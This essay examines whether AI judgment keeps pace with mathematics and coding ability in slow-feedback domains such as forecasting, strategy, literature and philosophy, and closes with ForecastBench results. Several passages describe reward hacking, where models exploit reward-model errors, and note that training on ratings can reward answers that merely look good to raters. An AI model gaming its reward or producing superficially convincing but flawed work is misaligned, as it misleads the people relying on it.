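# AI judgment in domains without fast feedback, and what it suggests about philosophy

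## What counts as judgment without fast feedback

Artificial intelligence has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check an answer almost immediately. The main examples are mathematics and programming, where software can verify a proof or run a program's tests. Much of what people want from a good adviser can't be checked this way. We can't score a forecast until we know the outcome, or see how well a business strategy works until a company tries it. Readers disagree about novels, and philosophers still dispute questions that Plato raised. If an AI system becomes much better at mathematics and code, does its judgment improve too?

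The evidence comes from four domains: forecasting, literary quality, strategic advice and research taste (skill at picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results). Philosophy is the hardest case, because no later event settles who was right. In a *checkable domain*, a program, proof checker or answer key can quickly show whether an output is right. In a *judgment-heavy domain*, the assessment of quality comes late, rests on disputed opinion, or never comes. The difference matters because of how developers train language models.

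### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed text. A token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 1% adds 4.6. Because the text contains the answer, feedback is instant and plentiful, but it measures only how well the model predicts what somebody wrote next, so a model gets full credit for correctly predicting the next line of a bad argument.

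Developers then train the model on example answers that people wrote, and after that on human ratings. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so an annotator sees two and picks the better. In an example from Liu and colleagues, somebody asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the rater prefers this answer. Developers use thousands of such choices to fit a *reward model*, a network that gives every answer a score *r*. The standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

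Only the differences between scores are meaningful here. The ratings rank answers but don't establish that any of them is good. The reward model also makes mistakes, and training tends to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. The language model may drift towards repetitive, wordy or overblown answers that score well but that people dislike.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a large example. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared each final answer with the known solution or ran the submitted code against prepared tests. Answers in the required format earned a further reward. The algorithm then took each answer's reward, subtracted the average of the 16 and divided by their standard deviation. If four answers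 are right and earn 1 while twelve are wrong and earn 0, each right answer ends up with about +1.73 and each wrong one with about −0.58, and the update makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from. The reward does not depend on the reasoning that led to the answer. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

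The same model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also limited at writing and open-ended questions, which DeepSeek blamed on the narrow focus of its training. For the version it named R1, the company added rewards from reward models, but it used the preference-based ones only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. This is one company's diagnosis of an early system, made without a controlled comparison, but it illustrates the difficulty of training judgment. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on this kind of training, describes the two methods as learning against a learned judge and learning against a program, but nobody has a program that can check the answers to most questions of judgment.

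### Four properties of feedback

*Feedback* is information about how good an answer was. It varies in delay, noise and source, and in whether there is a final verdict.

Delayed feedback matters because training runs in rounds. DeepSeek's run collected a new batch of answers about 650 times. If the verdicts on each batch had taken a week to arrive, the run would have lasted more than twelve years.

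Noise is how loosely feedback tracks real quality. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions, with lower scores better. The first forecaster's score is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't, an average advantage of only 0.01 per question. It takes roughly 340 independent questions of this kind before that lead is two standard errors above zero, so a single outcome is almost no evidence of who has the better judgment.

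Feedback may come from a program, an event, an expert, an ordinary reader or another AI system, and training moves a model towards whatever that source rewards. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using one of its own earlier models to judge which answer in each pair was better. It ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order and averaged the results, since a model's preference can depend on which answer comes first. This reduces the effect of answer order, but not the effect of any taste that the judging model brings to all four comparisons.

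Philosophy differs from other domains with slow feedback because it has no final verdict. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography who has long written about AI safety, contrasted it with mathematics, where a proof can settle any debate, sometimes after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws. Dai compared philosophy to a machine that may keep revising its output indefinitely. The machine has solved the problem if it eventually stops revising at the right answer, but an observer never knows whether the current answer is the last one. *Can AI do philosophy?*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, agrees that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable but argues that philosophers have still learned things, such as that logical positivism is false. If so, philosophy can make progress without a verdict that everybody must accept,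 but training a model on that progress would still require somebody to say which changes of opinion were improvements.

Studies of judgment have to treat something as the correct verdict, which researchers call the *ground truth*. It may be an event, a measured result, an expert's rating or a reader's choice. When the real verdict takes too long to arrive or can't be measured, researchers use a *proxy*, such as citations for scientific importance.

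| Domain | Delay | Noise | Who or what supplies the feedback | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Seconds with a proof checker or answer key; months with human referees | Very low | A program or expert referees | Yes, a proof |
| Forecasting | Days to years | High on one question, much lower over hundreds | The event | Yes, if the question was clear |
| Research taste | Hours for a small experiment, years for a research programme | High, since luck and execution also affect results | Experiments, peers, citations | For the result of an experiment; seldom for its importance |
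| Strategic advice | Months to years | Very high, since rivals and chance intervene | Markets, opponents, experts | Rarely, because nobody observes the advice not taken |
| Literary quality | Hours for a reader's reaction, decades for a reputation | High, since readers disagree | Readers, editors, critics | No |
| Philosophy | Days for an objection, centuries without consensus | Impossible to measure without an agreed truth | Other philosophers | None that all sides accept |

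Forecasting is difficult because indisputable answers arrive late, while literature is difficult because they never arrive, even though readers' opinions come soon. Good AI forecasting would therefore show that models can cope with delay and noise, but not how well they do when there is never an answer. Literature is closer to philosophy in that respect, though a reader's pleasure is at least part of what makes a novel good, whereas a reader's agreement does not make an argument sound.

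### Where the question comes from

The worry that AI might become technically brilliant but stay philosophically weak owes much to Dai. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) argues from the premise that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions. Dai saw a few ways to get them. People could solve the problems in advance and build the answers into AI, or come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning and program that instead. AI could also learn to philosophise from humans. Others had proposed halting technological progress for a "long reflection" of thousands or millions of years, or keeping AI under its users' control and hoping that enough of those users care about philosophy. Given competition, poor coordination and human weakness, Dai expected something to go wrong on every route.

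One reader dismissed this as an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that when people search for some time and find only difficult approaches, their failure is evidence that the problem is difficult. It is not very strong evidence, though, because few people had searched. In the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a stronger objection. He expected AI to end up with much the same profile of abilities as humans, so he saw no reason to expect a special gap in philosophy. Dai answered that science has "ground truths" in experiments and real-world outcomes, while philosophy has no counterpart. He added that developers might neglect philosophical ability because the market pays for technical ability. In 2019 this was speculation about future methods. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has since provided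 a concrete mechanism by which ground truths could lead to such a gap.

Few people worked on the problem. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai described the positions of four people he knew, without naming them. One expected to hand the philosophical questions to uploaded human minds. Another expected the problem to be fairly easy and felt pretty sure of an idea for solving it, but was too busy to publish or discuss the idea. A third kept the problem in the back of their mind. The fourth thought it was important but worked on something else.

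Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, from early 2024, compared AI philosophy to the image generators of the time, which produced attractive landscapes but drew hands with four or six fingers. The usual explanations were that clear pictures of hands made up a small part of the training data and that many other pictures of hands were too blurred or obstructed to help. Dai argued that philosophy has the same problem, because good examples are scarce and a lot of unhelpful text is labeled "philosophy". Philosophy also lacks three advantages that hands have: anyone can spot a bad hand, anatomy is well understood, and developers can always photograph more hands.

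Dai noted in a 2025 comment that hands had improved, although the leading models still could not count fingers properly and answered ten or twelve when shown a picture with eight. The improvement fits Dai's prediction that hands would prove fixable, but a sceptic can also cite it as a conspicuous gap in AI ability that closed within a few years, as such gaps often do. One of his readers drew a distinction that tests the analogy better. Good philosophy may exist in quantity and merely be hard to find and sort, in which case money and effort will help, or people may be unable to reliably tell good philosophy from bad, in which case they have no basis for sorting it. Dai gave some credence to both possibilities.

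In 2026 the research organisation Forethought interviewed Dai for its podcast. One topic was whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. "Wisdom" included both strategic and philosophical competence. This makes the worry easier to study, because strategic advice can sometimes be checked against its results.

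### Why a lag would matter

When a reader of the essay on hands asked Dai what would go wrong, he named three things. The effort to make superintelligent AI safe would fail. Technology would keep advancing faster than the wisdom needed to handle it, and people might, for example, use it to make their present values permanent to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology. AI systems built to persuade would produce bad philosophical arguments against which people had no defence. Dai distinguished these from bad economic policy, which a society can probably recover from.

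The reader was unconvinced, arguing that people would notice. Nobody would employ AI as a mathematician if it were bad at mathematics, or hand important decisions to an AI they knew to be incompetent. This is a good reply for crude incompetence. It is much weaker for fluent, well-organised work with flaws its readers can't detect, and training on human ratings rewards the appearance of quality. Another Forethought podcast episode discussed the reverse problem of whether people could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy.

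A lag in judgment would also cause problems well short of catastrophe. If a company or ministry has an AI that writes software in an afternoon but gives mediocre advice about what to build, it will carry out more projects, faster, without knowing any better which ones are worth doing.

### A matter of degree

Even in domains considered checkable, automatic checks can be wrong or incomplete. In contest mathematics, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a program that matches answers may reject a correct solution because the model wrote it in an unexpected form. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as verifiable, but acknowledges that code can pass weak tests without being correct. A proof checker doesn't assess whether a theorem was worth proving. More generally, Liu and colleagues argue that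 verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality that leaves out qualities such as helpfulness, tone and style.

Judgment-heavy domains also contain a good deal that a program can check. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies one-sided checks, where failing shows that an answer is wrong but passing shows only that it avoided the errors being checked for. Every domain in the table has some checks of this kind. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than one, the revenue in a business plan has to follow from its prices and volumes, a sonnet needs fourteen lines, and a philosophical theory should not contradict itself. Training against such checks could remove many blunders, but it would not separate a great sonnet from a competent one.

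People can also move a task along the scale. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points to tasks such as sudoku that are far easier to check than to solve, but many tasks become easy to check only after somebody writes an answer key or a set of tests. How much of philosophy could move this way is uncertain. One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argued that good philosophy needs feedback from reality like everything else, and that founding a company had cleared up more confusion than the same time spent reading and thinking could have. Dai asked which philosophical questions this was supposed to clarify. The commenter's best example was why people do what they do, an empirical question that a founder learns about quickly. Running a company would do little to settle whether a person has duties to people who do not yet exist.

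## Reasons to expect judgment to lag, and reasons to expect it to keep up

Under Wei's *verifier's law*, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily people can check the results, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He names five properties that make checking easier: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, the check's result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse.

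One of Wei's examples is the search for the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. This problem has all five properties, and it suits Google's AlphaEvolve, which works by guessing and checking. A forecast about next year's election has an answer that everyone will accept, and a computer can score thousands of such forecasts at once, but the check is slow and noisy. Philosophy arguably lacks all five properties. Wei therefore expects AI's intelligence to have a "jagged edge" and be much greater at verifiable tasks than at others.

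The law is about training on the task itself. To conclude from it that judgment will lag, one must also assume that models improve mainly at what their training rewards, that rewards are both accurate and easy to produce only in checkable domains, and that skill at checkable tasks transfers poorly to other tasks.

As evidence that rewards drive improvement, Wei cites the record of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and AI has solved most of them. He also notes that a test without those properties would struggle to become popular. The record shows that AI masters what people can measure easily, but it is much weaker evidence that AI fails at other tasks, because few people were measuring those.

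The premise about rewards is also open to challenge, since people can sometimes make a task checkable by writing an answer key. Philosophy has no such key, but Bentham's Bulldog argues that people recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it. A reader who could not match the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's work can still tell that it is excellent. If so, human philosophers could grade AI systems somewhat better than themselves, and those systems could grade their successors. Wei objects that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Both observations seem right, because recognising that an argument is impressive is different from checking whether each step holds. This chain of grading would be reliable only if the graders could check the steps.

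*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan that addresses whether what AI learns in training carries over to open-ended tasks. Narayanan, a computer scientist, holds that AI often has to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which means waiting for data and finding people willing to put up with its mistakes. Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, asked whether training on games, code and simulations might make that unnecessary. Narayanan agreed that strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count heavily against his view. Later sections discuss experiments on this kind of transfer.

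### What human experts need in order to learn

Psychologists studied a version of this problem in people before language models existed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, usually after thinking of only one option. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed.

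Their answer is that the environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the learner needs long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both, and some could detect a dangerous infection in a baby before the blood test turned positive. Long-range political forecasters have neither, and in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the experts. They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody can know, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

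They also found that experts are usually skilled at only some of the tasks in their field. An auditor may be excellent at judging accounts receivable and poor at spotting signs of fraud. Financial analysts get ample feedback on some short-term tasks, which builds their confidence, but feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous. Similarly, an AI model that has passed thousands of programming tests may write just as fluently about corporate strategy, and a user who has seen it succeed at programming has little reason to doubt it on strategy.

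Research on people may apply only partly to machines. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, the answer that comes to mind without deliberation, and current models can work through a question at length before answering. A model can also practise on far more cases than any nurse will see. A stronger objection to expecting a lag is that simple algorithms do comparatively well in the settings where human intuition fails. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Statistical methods are better at finding weak cues and apply them the same way every time, whereas people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

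With poor feedback, AI's judgment may therefore improve more slowly than its mathematics without falling behind human judgment, because poor feedback hurts people too. This reply works for forecasting but not for philosophy, which lacks the measurable outcomes and the stock of similar cases that a statistical rule needs.

Feedback can also be prompt and plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth's favourite example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who became known for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He felt patients' tongues, one after another, without washing his hands, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Hogarth called such an environment *wicked*, in contrast to a *kind* environment, where feedback is accurate and abundant and connects outcomes to the right actions.

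Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more exact by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they learned. If a manager hires people by a test score that predicts performance imperfectly but without bias, the environment is noisy but kind. It is wicked if the company never hires low scorers, because the manager can't find out how they would have done. It is also wicked if new recruits get excellent mentors, because the manager may credit the test for what the mentors achieved. Noise can make prediction harder in a kind environment than in some wicked ones, but a larger sample reduces noise, whereas it may do nothing about a systematic mismatch between the two settings.

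This matters for AI because the usual remedy for weak feedback is more feedback. More resolved questions should steadily improve a forecaster, provided the future resembles the past. But more case studies won't do the same for a strategist if they come only from companies that survived, or if nobody recorded what would have happened under the rejected plan. More ratings of philosophical arguments will make a model better at pleasing raters, which is different from being right. Hogarth and colleagues offer simulation as a way out. People who experienced simulated outcomes one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Simulation could help wherever somebody knows the rules well enough to build the simulator, but nobody knows them that well for a market ten years ahead or for ethics.

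### Counting the cost of delay

Delay is the easiest of these obstacles to quantify. Suppose a learner makes 100 forecasts every Monday for 52 weeks. The table shows how much feedback it receives, depending on how long each question takes to resolve. The third column uses the earlier example, in which roughly 340 questions were needed to tell a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who says 60%.

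| Each question resolves after | Verdicts by the end of the year | Wait until 340 verdicts are in | Full rounds of forecasting, checking and revising in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 5,200 | 4 weeks | 520 |
| One year | 100, all on the last day | 55 weeks | 10 |
| Ten years | 0 | Ten years and 3 weeks | 1 |

Asking a learner more questions at once gives it more outcomes to learn from, but no more chances to revise its method and test it again. If it makes a million ten-year forecasts on the same day, it still waits a decade for the first sign that its method is bad.

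Training on past questions avoids part of the wait. The answers are already known, as they are in a mathematics contest, so a developer can hide them from the model, ask it for a probability and score it within seconds. If the model's training text stops a year ago, all 5,200 of that year's one-week questions are available immediately, and the developer can train the model on them as many times as they like.

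Past questions remove most of the delay in feedback for short-range forecasts, but very little for long-range ones. Of the learner's one-year questions from after the training text ends, only the 100 from the first Monday have an answer yet, and none of the ten-year questions do. A 2016 question about 2026 is a poor substitute, because a model trained on text up to 2025 already has information about nine of the ten years. To practise real ten-year forecasts, it would need training text that ends ten years ago, and would then lack any information about the last decade.

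Even the 5,200 short questions teach the model less than 5,200 independent ones would, because one war or recession can settle hundreds of them together. A search tool may also turn up an article written after the event, which lets the model read the answer instead of forecasting it.

### Commercial incentives

Dai suspects that the market would neglect philosophical ability, and the same suspicion applies to other kinds of judgment. A buyer can see within a day whether an AI has fixed a bug, but may never find out whether its advice on a merger was sound, so an AI company gains less from improving the advice.

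Forecasting is an obvious exception. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, and another whose system was beating the stock market by 25%. The first founder did not expect to repeat this, since his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were arriving. Still, profits on that scale are a powerful reason to invest in judgment. Businesses also pay for strategic advice, and AI companies can use research taste in their own work. Philosophy has the smallest market of all. Weak incentives are therefore a better reason to expect AI to lag in philosophy than in judgment generally.

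### General ability, human text and evolution

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a common factor of general ability. If AI has something similar, and if training on mathematics and code raises it, judgment should improve even without direct feedback on it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this could happen in philosophy, because building superintelligence may require a general intelligence that discovers truths in every domain, but could see things going either way.

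A correlation between abilities would not settle whether judgment will keep up, because it has more than one possible cause. Bigger models trained on more text may be better at everything, which would produce a strong common factor even if practice at mathematics improved only mathematics. In that case, the factor would weaken as developers put more of their effort into training with verifiable rewards. A better test, to apply to the statistical evidence in a later section, is whether judgment keeps improving when all the extra training is on checkable tasks.

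A second argument is that models don't have to learn judgment from verdicts because people have already written much of it down. Pretraining data includes strategy memos, book reviews, referee reports, and philosophical arguments with the objections to them. Bentham's Bulldog notes that models pick up human intuitions this way, including that pointless intense pain is bad. But good examples are scarce in that text, as Dai suggested in the comparison with badly drawn hands, so a model may have good judgment without showing it. Later training on ratings could bring that judgment out, or it could favour arguments that merely look good to the raters.

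A model can also become better than the people it imitates. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a simple statistical model that predicted the clinician's judgments, using the weight that person seemed to give each of eleven test scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because they applied each clinician's policy without the clinician's inconsistency. Language models could gain from imitation in the same way, by leaving out errors that vary from one occasion to the next, but they would still copy any error that all the judges share.

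One argument for optimism is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, not correct answers to philosophical puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, which asks how to choose when a very reliable predictor has already acted on a guess about your choice. Yet selection produced a general capacity for reasoning, and people used it to do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that philosophical competence can arise as a by-product, and expects more of it in AI because developers will select for clear thinking more directly than evolution did.

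Each step is open to dispute. The analogy assumes that people have philosophical knowledge, which a sceptic can deny by pointing to how little philosophers agree on. It also assumes that reasoning leads towards truth. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that it may only lead towards coherence, in which case someone who starts from the wrong intuitions would end up consistent but mistaken. AI may also lack something that humans have, such as the experience of pain, without which it might be unable to see what is bad about pain. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AI could mirror the judgments of reflective people on such matters, or that people could build conscious AI.

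The analogy with evolution has a further difficulty, even if every step holds. The reasoning ability that humans gained as a by-product of evolution has led to quantum mechanics and a vast body of settled mathematics, while the main questions of ethics remain in dispute. Human history therefore supports the claim that philosophical ability can emerge without direct rewards, but it's also the best-known case of philosophy lagging behind mathematics. Philosophy may just be harder, in which case it should be harder for AI too.

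Bentham's Bulldog also describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with verifiable answers in forecasting, mathematics and the sciences, then consult the best performers on philosophy. The proposal assumes that good methods of reasoning will transfer to philosophy, which is a narrower assumption than that skill will transfer. Even this could be wrong, since simplicity may be an excellent guide to physical theories but a poor guide to morality, and the tests would not reveal that.

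### A limit set by chance

Everything so far assumes there is room for AI to surpass people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) deny this for some important tasks. Machines win easily at chess because human limitations such as slowness matter so much there. In other areas, they argue, people are already close to the limit, and most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because it comes from chance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction for persuading people to act against their own interests.

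Skill can lower a forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, only to a limit set by the uncertainty of the event. If an event's true chance is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)², and skill affects only the second term. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average and one who says 60% scores 0.22. If the best people are already that close, a superhuman forecaster has almost nothing left to gain.

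But the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster could have known. Suppose that deeper research would divide those 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 50% chance. A forecaster who could tell the groups apart would average 0.17, which is 0.04 better than the supposedly perfect score and four times the gap between the two forecasters above. So the dispute is about how much useful information people leave unused. The success of statistical rules against clinicians suggests that they sometimes leave a lot. Competitive markets suggest that they leave little, since traders have already searched for anything that would predict a share price.

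Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction needs care, because it's unclear how much to allow for well-known human weaknesses such as poor calibration (stating 80% for things that happen 65% of the time). If the allowance is large enough, the prediction is hard to refute. If AI beat every human team by being better calibrated, a defender could call that a minor human limitation, but someone who needed the forecasts would still prefer the AI.

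Strategic advice may have a different kind of ceiling. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan observes that running a company successfully means having an edge over competitors. If every company has the same excellent adviser, the adviser gives none of them an edge. Cotra replies that this would still be a very different world, since a company that refused AI advice might not be able to compete. Companies' measured success could therefore level off even while AI advisers become much more capable.

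### Three rival predictions

If AI improves mainly through direct rewards and little of that improvement transfers to other domains, it should keep improving quickly in checkable domains and slowly elsewhere. Forecasting would be ahead of literature and philosophy because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) already see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Large gains in judgment from training on mathematics and code alone would be strong evidence against this prediction.

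If judgment depends mostly on general ability, or if developers keep finding substitutes for slow feedback, the gap should eventually close, with each domain following mathematics after some delay. At any single moment, such a delay is easy to confuse with a lasting gap, because when AI improves rapidly, a domain that is only a year behind can look hopelessly weak. Over time, the delay should hold steady or shrink if the gap is closing, and lengthen if it is permanent.

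If chance sets the limit, AI should catch up with the best people and then stay near them, however much it improves at other things. This is now becoming testable in forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first AI victory in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, while Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found professionals ahead of the best bots by a margin that luck could easily explain. AI would be roughly level with human forecasters whether it was on its way past them or had reached a permanent ceiling. Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He expected a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. He later wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that researchers still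 need to learn how AI's success declines on less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

Progress in philosophy could level off too, probably because of limits in the graders' ability. Chance would not be the cause, since luck doesn't affect whether an argument is sound. Bentham's Bulldog allows that the ability to recognise good philosophy may at some point stop exceeding the ability to do it. A philosopher or an AI system grading a better thinker's work could then no longer tell an improvement from a mistake.

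## Forecasts scored against later events

Forecasting is the easiest of the four domains to score, because an event settles each question and nobody has to rate the reasoning behind the answer. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, observes that language models and human experts are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, so it helps to ask them something nobody yet knows. The psychologist Tetlock found that the experts he studied predicted politics no better than newspaper readers did. He later identified a small group of people with exceptional records and called them *superforecasters*. They are the usual standard for judging AI forecasters.

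### What a Brier score can show

If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, which averages 0.16. Someone who knows nothing about the subject and copies a betting market's implied probability of 70% scores 0.09 or 0.49, an average of 0.17. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so copying the market gives eight-ninths of the improvement that insight gives. As in the earlier example, it would take hundreds of questions to confirm a lead of 0.01.

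Forecasters who copy the market price score much worse than those who know the true chance only when the price is badly wrong. If the true chance is 95% and the price implies 70%, a forecaster who knows the true chance gets an average Brier score of about 0.05, while one who copies the price gets 0.11 (lower is better). A good score is therefore weak evidence of judgment unless it also beats the score the forecaster could have earned by looking up the prices and copying them.

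The questions also have to be about events that haven't happened yet, because a search on a past question can leak the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting website where people and AI systems compete on live questions, reviewed several claims of parity with top forecasters in May 2026 and distrusted them partly for this reason. In the study it considered the most careful, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on past questions and superforecasters scored 0.111, where lower is better. But 1.65% of the system's search results leaked later information, which may be enough to explain its small lead. The study's live trial had only 64 questions, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

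### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on events that haven't happened yet. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) describes the method. Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which software writes from templates and regularly updated statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its recent monthly average. The other half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. On the "tournament" leaderboard, developers can give their systems search tools, special training or any other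 help, and each market question comes with a recent market price.

ForecastBench's human standard is the median of forecasts that superforecasters made in a single round. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters took part, on 21 July 2024. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the code behind the analysis is public. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had answers.

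Current AI systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the market's own Brier score. For example, if an event happened after the market price implied a 90% chance, the market scored 0.01, and a forecaster who said 80% scored 0.04, which is 0.03 worse. If the price had implied only 40%, the market would have scored 0.36, and a forecaster who said 60% would have scored 0.16, which is 0.20 better. On their 57 market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, a lead of 0.017. The institute then adds the average difficulty of all market questions to everyone's result, which puts it back on the ordinary scale.

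Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that splits each score into question difficulty and forecaster skill. This works because many forecasters answer overlapping sets of questions. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, shares no questions with the superforecasters, so the institute compares them indirectly, through other models that link the two sets, and each additional link adds uncertainty.

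In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model, where lower is better. GPT-4, released about two years earlier, had scored 0.131. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

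By January 2026, the gap was 0.017. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2026) describes the two systems that shared second place. xAI gave its Grok model the question and search tools, then averaged eight of its forecasts. The startup Cassi built a longer process in which models break a question into smaller ones, search for recent information, discard what is irrelevant or out of date and make several forecasts, which another model combines.

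The superforecasters' lead then disappeared a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind all had systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large between equally accurate forecasters, was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All are well above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. But failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the human side of the comparison includes only 57 market questions.

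In May, AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions, which reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something usually happens. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like forecasting skill, but it warns that the two scores' margins of error largely overlap, so the evidence points to a tie more than to an AI lead.

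Harford gives later figures on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning just over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would also score 68.9. The top two scores are still much closer to 50 than to 100, although some of the gap to 100 may be due to chance that no forecaster could remove.

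These index numbers can be used to compare forecasters on the same day, but not to show a trend over time. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The newer questions were harder on average, and the institute adds that average difficulty to every forecaster's score.

### Metaculus's matches between people and bots

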